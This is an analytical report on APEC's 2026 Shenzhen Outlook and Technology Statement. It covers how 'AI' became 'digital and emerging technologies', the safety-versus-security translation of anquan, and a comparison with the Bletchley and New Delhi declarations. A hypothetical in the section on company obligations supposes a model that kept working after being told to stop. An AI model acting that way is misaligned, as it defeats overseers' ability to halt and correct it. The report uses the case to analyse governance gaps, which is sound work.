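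The same paragraph contains the only passage on risk in the innovation part. The leaders encourage economies to address "potential risks" such as online scams, data breaches and the deliberate use of "digital and emerging technologies" to do harm. In July the digital ministers had acknowledged the same three as risks, without the word "potential", which doesn't suit scams that the ministers had found alarming. All three examples involve criminals, careless handling of data or other human misconduct. The list omits accidents, unreliable systems and AI that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Because the leaders wrote "such as" before the list, governments could read these risks into the text, but they don't have to.

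The leaders then recognise that respect for intellectual property matters when companies and researchers develop digital and emerging technologies. The most obvious application is to training AI models on copyrighted books, images and music, though the leaders do not mention it. Their language on intellectual property is firmer earlier in the Outlook, in paragraph 7, where they are "committed" to better protection and enforcement, and to continued work on the difficulties faced by innovators, creators and other rights holders.

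The leaders recognise the "vital role" of data in "powering digital transformation". They promise to continue cooperating on the flow of data across borders, trust in digital transactions, and data protection and privacy. Except for the sentence on the role of data, this is the wording the trade ministers used in May. At the July roundtable, China had promoted the idea of putting data to use, and Chen had presented it as a novelty two days before the leaders adopted their text. The idea appears only briefly, in the next paragraph, where the leaders say they will "advance data utilization to fuel innovation". They do not define data utilization or create any new work on it.

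Paragraph 13 comes closest to addressing AI. The leaders commend APEC's "discussions on digital and emerging technologies", give the AI Initiative as an example, and endorse the Technology Statement "to continue this important work". Since that work includes AI, the commitments on digital and emerging technologies cover AI too, though the leaders do not define the phrase. In ordinary use it also covers cloud computing, robotics and quantum computers, among other things, so an economy that taught shopkeepers to accept digital payments could fairly report that it had promoted the adoption of such technologies.

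The leaders then promise to support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches" and the adoption of the technologies in every sector of the economy. The word "responsible" is the closest the paragraph comes to Chen's announcement. They also want governments to use the technologies in public services, including health care, and to give small firms access to digital tools. They say they "will continue to invest" in the necessary infrastructure. The wording is firm, but they give no sum or date and don't say what counts as investment, and most members were already investing.

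These paragraphs contain no equivalent of Chen's other phrase, "safe deployment". The word "safe" appears elsewhere in the Outlook, in connection with transport links. The leaders also did not repeat their call from Gyeongju for secure, accessible, trustworthy and reliable AI.

### Sentences that used to mention AI

Several passages in the Outlook closely resemble sentences that APEC members had adopted earlier, except that the term "AI" has gone:

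- The trade ministers were "committed to harnessing AI's benefits for trade" in May. In paragraph 6 of the Outlook, the leaders make the same commitment about "emerging technologies".
- In July, APEC's digital ministers acknowledged the "misuse of AI and other emerging technologies". The leaders refer to the misuse of "digital and emerging technologies".
- The members commended "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" to AI at the Chengdu forum. The leaders use the same two adjectives in a sentence about digital and emerging technologies.
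- At the forum the members also called data flows critical to the development of AI. In November the leaders connected data with digital transformation and with innovation.

Four such changes in the same direction suggest that somebody wanted the term "AI" out of the leaders' text, or at least that negotiators agreed on a substitute and applied it consistently. In paragraphs 12 and 13, the leaders use "digital and emerging technologies" eight times, not counting the title of the Technology Statement. They kept "AI" only in proper names.

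The Chinese version of the Outlook supports this reading. In the Xinhua text carried by 川观新闻's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the leaders warn of the deliberate misuse of artificial intelligence (人工智能, *rengong zhineng*) "and other emerging technologies", which is the July wording. The translator may have worked from an earlier draft and missed a late change, or a Chinese official may have copied the sentence from the ministers' statement. Either way, the Chinese version includes AI among the risks, unlike the English version. APEC negotiates in English, so the members agreed on the English wording.

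The two versions also differ on data. The English says the leaders will cooperate on "facilitating" the flow of data across borders, while the Chinese says they will cooperate on cross-border data flows, without indicating that the flows should become easier. The Chinese also refers to the security of digital transactions where the English refers to business and consumer trust in them. These may only be a translator's choices, but the Chinese wording is easier to reconcile with China's restrictions on sending data abroad.

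### The rest of the Outlook

The remaining paragraphs deal broadly with economic growth, from public finance to fisheries, and add little on AI. In the Chinese text, the leaders stress the need to prepare workers for the future of work so that they can benefit from technological progress. They support the use of digital and emerging technologies in farming. On energy, they encourage voluntary cooperation to provide reliable and affordable power for developing these technologies, and to use the technologies to improve energy systems. Data centres are presumably the main reason they mention power supply, since AI companies need a great deal of electricity.

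AI appears by name once more, near the end, in a list of the year's ministerial meetings. The leaders "note" (注意到) that these meetings, including the one on digital affairs and AI, and Digital Week took place. They do not endorse or even welcome the resulting statements, although a few words later they commend the results of the joint meeting of foreign and trade ministers. The Chengdu statements therefore keep the diplomatic status they had in July, as texts from ministers and from a forum, and the leaders have not added their own authority to the language on secure AI development.

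The leaders' Outlook and Technology Statement also leave out open source. In July, the ministers and the forum had both encouraged support for open-source models, provided that developers took strong security measures.

### The Technology Statement

The Technology Statement has six numbered paragraphs. In the English text from APEC (2026), "AI" occurs only in the title of the AI Initiative, which the leaders commend as earlier work. They write about "digital and emerging technologies" in every paragraph but the last.

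The third paragraph is about employment. The leaders say they "strive" to use the technologies to promote education, "high-quality and full employment" and prosperity for all. They are committed to a market-oriented environment in which businesses can modernise and create good jobs. They will help small firms adopt the technologies, both because these firms employ many people and to draw workers out of the informal economy, where they have no contracts or social insurance. They also encourage employers to use the technologies to improve working conditions and "occupational safety and health". This is the only mention of safety in the Technology Statement, and it concerns accidents and illness at work.

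The same paragraph contains the bluntest sentence in the two documents: "We will protect the rights of workers." The leaders do not qualify this promise, but they do not list the rights either, and members' labour laws differ greatly. In Xinhua's Chinese version, the leaders promise to "strengthen" the protection of workers, which implies that they already protect them.

The fourth paragraph covers skills. The leaders reaffirm a commitment to build technological capabilities "at all levels" and "endeavor" to widen digital access. They want more digital literacy training, including retraining for people whose work is changing, further training for those who stay in their jobs, and vocational courses. They acknowledge that people start from different levels of knowledge. They also encourage public and private employment services to use the technologies to match workers with vacancies.

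The leaders refer to "labor market transformation" and "workforce transitions", but never mention the possibility that AI will eliminate jobs faster than it creates them. They promise retraining, which would be relevant to a worker who loses a job to automation, but say nothing about unemployment pay, notice periods or who should pay for the courses. The whole text is based on the assumption that the technologies will be good for employment if people have the right skills. Economists disagree about this, and the leaders give no argument for it.

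In the fifth paragraph, the leaders encourage economies to adopt the technologies "where appropriate" in trade, energy, agriculture and other sectors, and support their use in education, transport and health care. The aim is to improve public services, make them more accessible and increase employment.

The last paragraph assigns the follow-up to the Human Resource Development Working Group, which deals with labour, education and skills. The group is to work with other APEC bodies, the business council and PECC. The senior officials' annual report on economic and technical cooperation will cover progress, but the leaders set no final review date. Labour specialists, rather than the Digital Economy Steering Group, which reviews the AI Initiative, will therefore have the main responsibility for the only new leaders' text on technology from Shenzhen.

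The leaders do not mention data, intellectual property, privacy, cybersecurity or misuse in the six paragraphs. The Technology Statement contains nothing about the consensus on safe AI use that Chen had announced.

### The four texts compared

The table compares China's proposal, as EconoTimes summarised it, with the statement from the Chengdu forum and the two documents that the leaders adopted. Because the EconoTimes summary is short, the Chinese draft may have covered subjects that are blank in the first column.

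| | China's proposal (16 November) | Chengdu Forum Statement (24 July) | Shenzhen Outlook (19 November) | Technology Statement (19 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention of AI | Main subject | Main subject | In English, only in the names of the AI Initiative and a ministerial meeting | Only in the name of the AI Initiative |
| Mention of safety | Safe and trusted development of AI | Secure development and deployment of AI | None for AI; a "secure" innovation ecosystem and action against misuse | Only safety at work |
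| Data | Not in the summary | Members "will work to facilitate" cross-border flows | Continued cooperation on cross-border flows, privacy and data protection | None |
| Intellectual property | Not in the summary | Respect for it when supporting open-source models | Respect for it in developing technology; a commitment to better enforcement | None |
| Access | Action on digital divides; shared benefits | Education and training for all; support for every economy to take part | Narrower divides between social groups and between town and country | Wider digital access; more skills training |
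| What members take on | Encouraging AI in health care, education and energy | Mostly encouragement; policy dialogues on AI | Continued investment and cooperation, without figures or dates | Protection of workers' rights; support for training; annual reporting |

The leaders kept nearly everything in the Chinese proposal about the use and spread of technology. Health care, education, energy and digital divides all appear in at least one of the two documents they adopted. Neither document includes the proposal's call for safe and trusted development of AI. The closest wording is "responsible approaches" and the sentence on misuse.

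Intellectual property became more prominent between Chengdu and Shenzhen. In Chengdu it was one of three conditions on support for open-source models. In Shenzhen the leaders left out open-source models but gave intellectual property its own sentence under innovation and a stronger commitment under trade.

The later documents rank higher than the Chengdu statement because the leaders adopted them. Members therefore ended the year with more specific language on AI in the Chengdu statement and vaguer language in the leaders' documents. They quite possibly accepted the vaguer language to reach agreement, but other explanations fit as well, including a preference for a broad term that will not become outdated quickly.

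### Is the Technology Statement China's AI text?

There is no public confirmation that the Technology Statement began as China's AI proposal, but the evidence points that way.

Some of the evidence linking the Technology Statement to China's proposed AI text is circumstantial. In August China asked for outcomes on trade, connectivity, and AI and the digital economy. In November the leaders adopted three accompanying documents, on trade, connectivity and technology, so the Technology Statement takes the place the AI text would have had. The statement also covers the three sectors in the proposal, and the leaders introduce it in the Outlook directly after the AI Initiative, as a continuation of the same work.

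The best evidence that "digital and emerging technologies" replaced "AI" is how awkwardly the phrase often fits. It occurs 14 times in the body of the statement. The leaders want to build "digital and emerging technologies capabilities", to guide people through "the digital and emerging technologies transition", and to allow for different levels of "digital and emerging technologies literacy". "AI capabilities", "the AI transition" and "AI literacy" would all be ordinary English. The leaders also mention "digital literacy" just before "digital and emerging technologies literacy", so the longer phrase is mostly repetition, whereas "AI literacy" would have added something. In paragraph 13 of the Outlook, they write of "digital and emerging technologies transformation", and the corresponding goal in the AI Initiative was "AI transformation".

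It is therefore very likely that an earlier draft had "AI" in many of these places and that negotiators replaced it too late for anyone to smooth the sentences. The Chinese title gives a little more support. Xinhua's version has only "emerging technologies", without "digital", although the Chinese text uses the full phrase throughout. The drafters may have changed the title and the text at different times, though a translator could also have shortened a long title.

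This does not quite prove that the draft was the one APEC described on 16 November. China might have had a separate text on AI and jobs, perhaps from the 2026 meeting of human resources ministers, and negotiators might have merged the two or dropped one. "High-quality and full employment" is the usual English translation of a Chinese government slogan, which suggests that Chinese officials drafted at least part of the section on jobs, but does not show which draft they were working on. Most plausibly, the Technology Statement is based at least partly on China's AI text, and the language on safety was dropped along the way. It is unknown whether that happened in the same round of changes that removed the term "AI".

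It is also unknown who asked for the changes. The United States is an obvious candidate because Kuriyama singled out its delegation as working on the wording. But he described it as working with other economies towards a common text, and he did not say what it wanted changed. Any of the 21 members could have objected, and China could have offered the broader term itself to save the document. The objection was probably to a second leaders' text on AI, or to one that China had written, rather than to the term "AI", which all the members had accepted in Gyeongju a year earlier and their ministers had used freely in May and July. That is a guess, as no delegation has explained its position.

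### Declaration or Outlook

The main document changed its name between 13 and 19 November, from the declaration that Mao Ning had expected to an "Outlook". The Chinese title also changed, to *zhanwang* (展望, "a look ahead"). Nobody involved has publicly explained why.

The new name may simply reflect the host's preference for a title that looks to the future. China had given a leaders' text an unusual title before. When it hosted the summit in 2014, the leaders adopted the Beijing Agenda, a title that can be explained without a failed negotiation. The new name could also have been a concession, because a declaration sounds like a statement of what governments have agreed, and an outlook sounds more like a forecast. If one member had refused to sign up to a Shenzhen declaration, a softer title would have been easy to concede, since the document is voluntary under any name.

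The document kept the same form when its title changed. It opens with "We, the Economic Leaders of APEC" and has numbered paragraphs, and the leaders adopted it by consensus. APEC (2026) published it on its website under the heading "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration".

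## What "safe" and "responsible" mean in the APEC texts

The AI Initiative, the two Chengdu statements, the Shenzhen Outlook and the Technology Statement do not define "safe", "secure" or "responsible", and their English versions never call for "safe" AI. The word "safe" came from Chen's press conference, accounts of China's proposal and news reports. Much of the confusion comes from one Chinese term.

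### One Chinese word, two English ones

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which English speakers usually distinguish. A system is safe if it does no harm, and secure if it resists attack. A medical chatbot that nobody can hack is secure, but it is unsafe if it recommends a fatal dose. If a chatbot gives sound advice but can be hacked, it is safe only until an intruder takes it over.

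In the Chinese version of the Outlook, which the Chinese news site 中国网 reprinted from Xinhua, the leaders use both senses of *anquan* in one sentence about food. *Liangshi anquan* (粮食安全) is food security, or having enough to eat, and *shipin anquan* (食品安全) is food safety, or food that does not make people ill. Chinese readers can tell the two apart because the word for "food" changes. The wording doesn't make this distinction for AI, so *rengong zhineng anquan* can mean either AI safety or AI security.

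Chinese regulators use the word even more broadly. Since 2023 they have required many companies to complete an *anquan* assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, and the rules cover political content the government considers a threat to the state. A Chinese official who speaks of "safe" AI may therefore mean censoring political content as well as preventing accidents and hacking, though there is no sign that other APEC members accepted that meaning.

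The Chengdu Forum Statement, formally APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), most clearly shows how the choice of English word affects the meaning. The Chinese version uses *anquan* five times, and the English version has "secure" or "security" each time. The third column below gives another translation that the Chinese would allow.

| Chinese | Agreed English | Also possible | What would change |
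|---|---|---|---|
| 安全发展和部署 | "secure development and deployment" | safe development and deployment | The heading would include harm that involves no attacker |
| 安全优先的人工智能发展 | "AI development that prioritizes security" | safety-first AI development | Developers would put avoiding harm before speed |
| 安全且有韧性的人工智能基础设施 | "secure and resilient AI infrastructure" | safe and resilient AI infrastructure | Very little, since data centres mainly need protection from attacks and breakdowns |
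| 尊重安全、数据保护和知识产权 | "respecting security, data protection and intellectual property rights" | respecting safety, data protection and so on | Governments that support open-source models would also weigh the harm those models could do |
| 强大安全保障措施 | "strong security assurance" | strong safety safeguards | Developers of open-source models would check for dangerous behaviour as well as for tampering |

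The second line matters most. "Safety-first AI development" would guide decisions about how fast to build advanced AI, but a company can follow "AI development that prioritizes security" by guarding its model well, regardless of what the model can do.

APEC members agreed on the English text, so they accepted "secure". They could also have chosen "safe", which APEC used in other contexts. A day before the forum, APEC's digital ministers said in their statement that they wanted a "safe, secure, reliable, trusted and resilient digital environment". In November the leaders used "safe" for transport links and "safety" for conditions at work, and the Chinese versions of both passages use *anquan*. Someone may have deliberately avoided "safe" for AI, or the drafters may have just repeated "secure" from the AI Initiative.

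The English word "security" can also have a broad meaning. In 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which still tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. A member could therefore read "prioritizes security" broadly. Spanish *seguridad* and Russian *bezopasnost* are about as broad as *anquan*, so translating the text into either language also removes the distinction between "safety" and "security". Readers in Chile and Russia may therefore interpret the sentence more broadly than readers in Australia do.

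Reports of the forum used both "safe" and "secure". When it announced the statement, APEC (2026) wrote of AI that is "secure, responsible and inclusive". Two days later, in its account of the discussion, APEC reported that the Chinese minister Zhuang Rongwen called for AI that is "open, safe and people-centered". MLex, a news service on regulation, summarised the text in *APEC economies issue AI-cooperation statement at China forum* (2026) as a call for "collaboration on AI safety". Chen and Cui kept to "security" in their English article for a Chinese newspaper, so the switch to "safety" did not always come from the Chinese side.

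If Reuters had used the agreed English terms in November, its report would have had Chen speaking of "secure deployment" and "responsible adoption", and Stan's headline about a consensus on "safe AI use" would have been hard to write.

### Building, releasing and using

Safety also means different things during development, deployment and use. Development covers choosing the training data, training the model and testing the finished model. Deployment means putting the model into service, including deciding who gets access and monitoring for problems. Use is what a hospital, bank or individual then does with it.

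A developer can retrain a model that behaves badly, while a hospital that uses the model can only restrict it, check its answers or stop using it. Careful use prevents many ordinary accidents, but it cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model.

"Responsible" appears at all three stages in the APEC texts, though mostly at the last. In the AI Initiative, APEC's leaders encourage efforts to raise "public awareness on responsible use of AI", which they expect to strengthen consumer confidence. The digital ministers want small firms to adopt digital products responsibly, and they mention the "responsible development" of AI systems in a sentence about teaching policymakers to understand AI. Members therefore gave responsibility mainly to consumers, small firms and officials. Only the ministers addressed the technology industry directly, in their line on accountability.

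Of the five texts, only the Forum Statement has a heading on secure development. Under it, members soon move on to infrastructure and data flows without describing how a developer should build or check a model. They and the ministers come closest to doing so in a shared sentence on open-source models, which says "security assurance" should run through both development and deployment.

The heading on responsible adoption also differs between the two languages. The Chinese uses *yingyong* (应用), "application", which is about how people use a technology, while "adoption", the agreed English word, is more about whether they take it up. An economy could measure adoption by counting the firms that use AI, without checking what they do with it.

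In APEC's English text of the Outlook, the leaders promise to support "human-centric innovation, responsible approaches, and the adoption of digital and emerging technologies". These are three separate items, so "responsible approaches" could be approaches to anything. In the Chinese text, the leaders support taking a responsible approach to promoting the application of these technologies, which at least connects the approach to the technologies. Neither version indicates what an irresponsible approach would be. The Technology Statement is almost entirely about AI use and has nothing on responsible or secure AI.

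### The risks that members named

The APEC texts name few risks. The digital ministers and the leaders both named data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse. In APEC's 2025 statement from Incheon, the ministers had also referred to risks "related to safety, trust, reliability and accessibility", but gave no examples. The Forum Statement twice mentions addressing risks without naming any, and the AI Initiative and the Technology Statement do not list any.

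Data breaches and scams are familiar crimes or failures that AI can make worse, for example when a fraudster clones the voice of a victim's daughter. Deliberate misuse is a much wider category. As worded, it could include a criminal using a model to attack a power grid or to get help making a biological weapon. But the ministers used their strongest language about scams and gave no example of a catastrophe.

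The list does not include loss of human control, where an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot easily stop or correct it. Xi Jinping has spoken about human control of AI, but members included nothing about it in the five texts.

They also did not ask anyone to test a model before release, report incidents or limit the development of very advanced models. The ministers do want economies to exchange information about scams, breaches and misuse, which could develop into a way of sharing incident reports. The leaders promise closer cooperation on standards and conformity assessment, but for trade in general. The "impact reviews" in the AI Initiative are voluntary and concern AI's effects on an economy, not the behaviour of a particular model.

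Wei Wei of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has gone a little further than the agreed texts, saying China would work with APEC economies on "risk monitoring and emergency response", according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. The offer came from one ministry, but members agreed in Chengdu that their future policy dialogues could take up "other emerging issues", which leaves room for such topics.

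### Bletchley and New Delhi

Governments have been more explicit elsewhere. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England and agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They focused on frontier AI, mainly general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also recognised "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what people want.

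The Bletchley Declaration gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through measures including safety testing and evaluations. It clearly stated who should do what, although it was voluntary and didn't specify what results would count as passing.

The most recent summit in the series took place in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth, after Bletchley, Seoul and Paris (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The declaration that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published is much closer to APEC's language. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants recognise "the importance of security in AI systems" and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and most of it concerns access to AI, skills, science and growth.

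| | The five APEC texts | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of human control | No mention | A possible source of substantial risk | No mention |
| Testing before release | None required; support for "security assurance" in open-source models | Safety testing by developers, without a fixed stage | None required; a voluntary platform with tools and benchmarks |
| Incident reporting | None; exchange of information on scams, breaches and misuse | None; openness about plans to monitor harmful abilities | No mention |
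| Limits on advanced models | None | None | None |

So even the Bletchley Declaration covers only two of these four subjects. APEC's 21 members divide into three groups according to which declaration they joined:

- **Both:** Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024.
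- **New Delhi only:** Mexico, Peru and Russia.
- **Neither:** Brunei, Hong Kong, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea, Chinese Taipei, Thailand and Vietnam.

Ten of the 21 members never accepted the Bletchley wording on control and catastrophic harm, and they could have done so at APEC. Absence from these lists does not prove disagreement, because Britain invited a fairly small group in 2023, and Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei rarely sign declarations meant for countries.

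China and the United States, by contrast, both accepted that wording in 2023, so its absence from the APEC texts can't mean that they were never able to agree on it. They may have changed their minds since, or thought it unsuitable for APEC. New Delhi suggests that the change wasn't limited to APEC.

### What the texts would ask of a company

Suppose a company in an APEC economy is about to release a powerful new model and plans to sell access to it in all 21 APEC economies. In the company's tests, the model found previously unknown weaknesses in banking software. In a few tests, it also kept working after being told to stop. The company has not told anyone outside the company about these results.

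The AI Initiative does not require the company to do anything before the release. Its government may voluntarily review how ready the economy is for AI and exchange experience with other members, but neither activity involves examining this model.

The Chengdu Ministerial Statement is the only one of the five that addresses the company's conduct as a developer. The ministers encourage industry to "enhance accountability" and to promote secure, reliable and resilient use. The company could reasonably claim to have done both by publishing some principles and appointing a responsible executive. The ministers also call on the company's government to promote innovation that addresses deliberate misuse, which clearly covers the discovery about banking software. The government might fund better defences for banks without having to ask whether the company had found anything.

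The Forum Statement adds only that the government should consider policies, such as compulsory testing, to address risks, but it does not have to adopt any. The government can also raise the matter at an APEC policy dialogue, possibly months after the release.

The leaders' documents from Shenzhen add very little. The Outlook encourages economies to address the potential misuse of digital and emerging technologies, and it supports "responsible approaches". The company's government could cite either phrase to justify acting, but it could equally cite the sentence on adopting the technologies in every sector to justify not acting. The Technology Statement promises to protect workers' rights and support retraining, which could matter to people whose jobs the model affects but has no bearing on whether the model is ready for release.

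If the company publishes the model for anyone to download, both Chengdu statements encourage governments to support it, provided that the developers use strong security assurance. A company without such assurance might miss out on a grant or a public contract, but the statements would not stop it from publishing.

None of the five texts calls for an investigation into why the model ignored an instruction to stop. Under the Bletchley Declaration, the company would at least have a recognised responsibility to test for this behaviour and be open about its plans for dealing with it. A legislator or journalist could cite the declaration when asking for the results. Only national law could impose an enforceable duty to delay the release or report the tests, and members' laws differ greatly.

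### Should a trade forum deal with the gravest risks?

Participants at the Chengdu forum gave one argument for concentrating on use. According to APEC's account, they thought the next challenge was to turn AI into benefits for businesses and communities rather than to develop more powerful models. That fairly describes most members' situation. Papua New Guinea and Brunei do not build the most advanced models, but their governments must decide whether a hospital should buy an AI system and how to protect people from scams. APEC's officials can also share useful experience on these subjects.

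There is also a case for dividing the work between APEC and more specialized bodies. APEC's officials know about trade, customs and telecommunications, and few of them can judge an evaluation of a frontier model. The leaders noted in the AI Initiative that it complements the work of "specialized international organizations". Adding language on catastrophic risk could also have kept the members from agreeing on a text about skills or data, since a single objection can block a passage.

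But APEC also includes the economies that build the most advanced models. The United States and China can influence how these models are developed, and the other 19 members will be affected by the results. Adopting AI responsibly does not protect a government from a badly controlled system in another country. Companies are also still building more powerful models, regardless of what the participants in Chengdu considered the next challenge.

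The division-of-labour argument depends on some other body covering what APEC omits. It was more convincing in 2023, when the Bletchley countries had just taken up frontier risks and promised to continue. After New Delhi, members can't assume that the AI summits are filling the gap. National institutes and laws may fill it in some places, but seven members joined neither summit declaration.

Without becoming a safety regulator, APEC could have used one sentence to recognise the risk of losing control of AI, or encouraged developers to test advanced models before release. Either step would have involved about the same level of commitment as everything else the members adopted. A forum on trade and growth has good reasons to give most of its attention to the use of AI, but those reasons do not explain why it gave none to the harm a model could cause without an attacker or a criminal.

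## Why the United States and China could accept the same text

On 19 November Donald Trump told the other APEC leaders that the United States would not let anyone stifle AI. That afternoon Xi Jinping asked him for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. By the evening both governments had adopted the Shenzhen Outlook and the Technology Statement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting. They differ mainly over international rules, and neither document contains any.

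### What the United States wants

Trump opened his speech to the leaders with AI. According to *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he called it the greatest technological change since the industrial revolution and said he was proud that the United States led the world in it. He also said AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", which people had to manage very carefully.

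News agencies disagree about one word in Trump's speech. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, reported for the Associated Press that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, and Anadolu used the same word. But *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), a report by the Indian agency IANS that relied on notes from the White House press pool, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Someone may have misheard him. The difference matters because a government can reject globalist regulation and still regulate at home, while opposition to robust regulation would also cover national laws. More of these reports use "globalist", and the word suits a speech to 20 other economies.

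His other statements that autumn pointed in several directions:

- On 13 September he played down the need to check AI and worried about losing the American lead over China. He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).
- On 24 September, before talks with Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported.
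- On 29 September he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies. The remark is in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.
- By 9 November he was open to some guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

For most of this period, Trump tolerated the idea of light safeguards but consistently opposed anything that might slow American companies. He was willing to talk to China about AI as long as the talks did not limit what those companies could build.

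The United States also wants to sell its AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote exports of complete American AI packages that combine chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for exporting these packages to allies and partners and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that deal with AI. The plan said that too many of those bodies had advocated burdensome regulation.

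This policy makes much of the APEC wording attractive to Washington. When a government in Southeast Asia promises to adopt AI in its hospitals and train its civil servants to use it, American companies gain potential customers. The Chengdu Forum Statement praises market-oriented approaches, and the leaders later used the same words. This language also matches how the administration describes its own policy.

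### A technology with two names

In September Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in all its documents. He later wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term. But in November Chinese officials were still using "artificial intelligence" in their English accounts of Xi's remarks.

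The new American name for AI may help explain why the leaders wrote "digital and emerging technologies" in Shenzhen when ministers had earlier written "AI". The ministers adopted their texts in May and July, before the name changed. By November the American delegation was working for a president who had rejected the old term, and the other members had little reason to accept the new one, which most researchers reserve for machines far more capable than people. A broader phrase would have avoided the argument. This would also explain why "AI" survived only in the names of the AI Initiative and a ministerial meeting, which both predate the change.

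No delegation has confirmed this. It also doesn't explain why the language on safe development was lost, since that language could have referred to emerging technologies instead. But it makes an objection to the term "AI" itself more likely than it would seem from the texts from earlier in the year.

### What China wants

China wants governments to agree on international rules for AI and would like to host the organization that helps write them. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. He warned that AI could otherwise be limited to a few countries and companies.

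Xi took up the proposal himself at the APEC summit in Gyeongju that autumn. According to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*, he said the organization could set governance rules and increase cooperation, and Chinese officials suggested Shanghai as its seat. Reuters noted that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies. Trump had already flown home when Xi made his case to the leaders.

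Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, six days before the digital ministers met in Chengdu. He called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Shared standards could make AI products easier to check and trade. They would also help Chinese companies sell abroad, especially if Chinese engineers had helped write the standards.

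Chinese officials argue that fairness requires giving every country a say in AI and a share of the benefits, and that no group of countries should keep the technology to itself. This argument appeals to governments that cannot build advanced models. It also helps China oppose American export controls, because treating AI as a public good gives it an argument against restrictions on chips.

Xi also emphasised growth in Shenzhen. IANS quotes him as calling the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth". He urged members to improve the flow of data across borders and to use AI to upgrade their industries. He promised $20 million for APEC cooperation and announced new institutions for digital technology, cross-border data flows, clean energy and small businesses. The sum is small for 21 economies, but the leaders' documents give no sum at all for AI.

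China hosted the summit but accepted documents that do not mention its main international proposals: the organization, common rules and shared AI standards that Xi had called for. It still got language on adoption, skills and digital access, which it also wanted.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times, Singapore). It was their third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. Neither side's published account includes a joint text on AI.

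According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) carries the official account, which has "security risks" in the same sentence. So even China's own agencies translated *anquan* differently in the same remark.

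Xi had made a similar appeal for safeguards in Washington, which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasted with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi was therefore willing to discuss loss of control with the United States.

The Chinese foreign ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes. Xinhua left that out of its English report and quoted him mainly on the good state of relations and on Taiwan.

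The American accounts come mostly from interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured regulation of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (2026), whose headline describes the rules as "moderate". News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), a partly automated summary that cites Reuters, reports that the two leaders want to work on "reasonable" rules, and that Trump would not veto reasonable safeguards at home but objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. These remarks are compatible with his speech to the leaders if he meant rules that each government makes for itself, or that the two governments discuss only with each other.

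The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement. He told CNBC that both presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which cites Reuters. He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and counted the agreement among the main achievements of the trip.

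Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed at the APEC summit in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more, since armies could use AI in many major operations that don't involve nuclear weapons. But its only source is one American official. Xi's remark about human control is consistent with that version without confirming it, because he did not mention military decisions in either Chinese account.

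| Subject | Chinese accounts | American accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | Xi called for communication and coordination against "safety" or "security" risks | Trump said both leaders favoured regulation |
| Human control | Xi said AI must always remain under it | Bessent said both leaders agreed on it for major military decisions |
| "Super intelligence" | Trump called for cooperation on it | Trump said both leaders had a strong interest in it |
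| New AI mechanism | None described | None named |

### Where "minimum guardrails" came from

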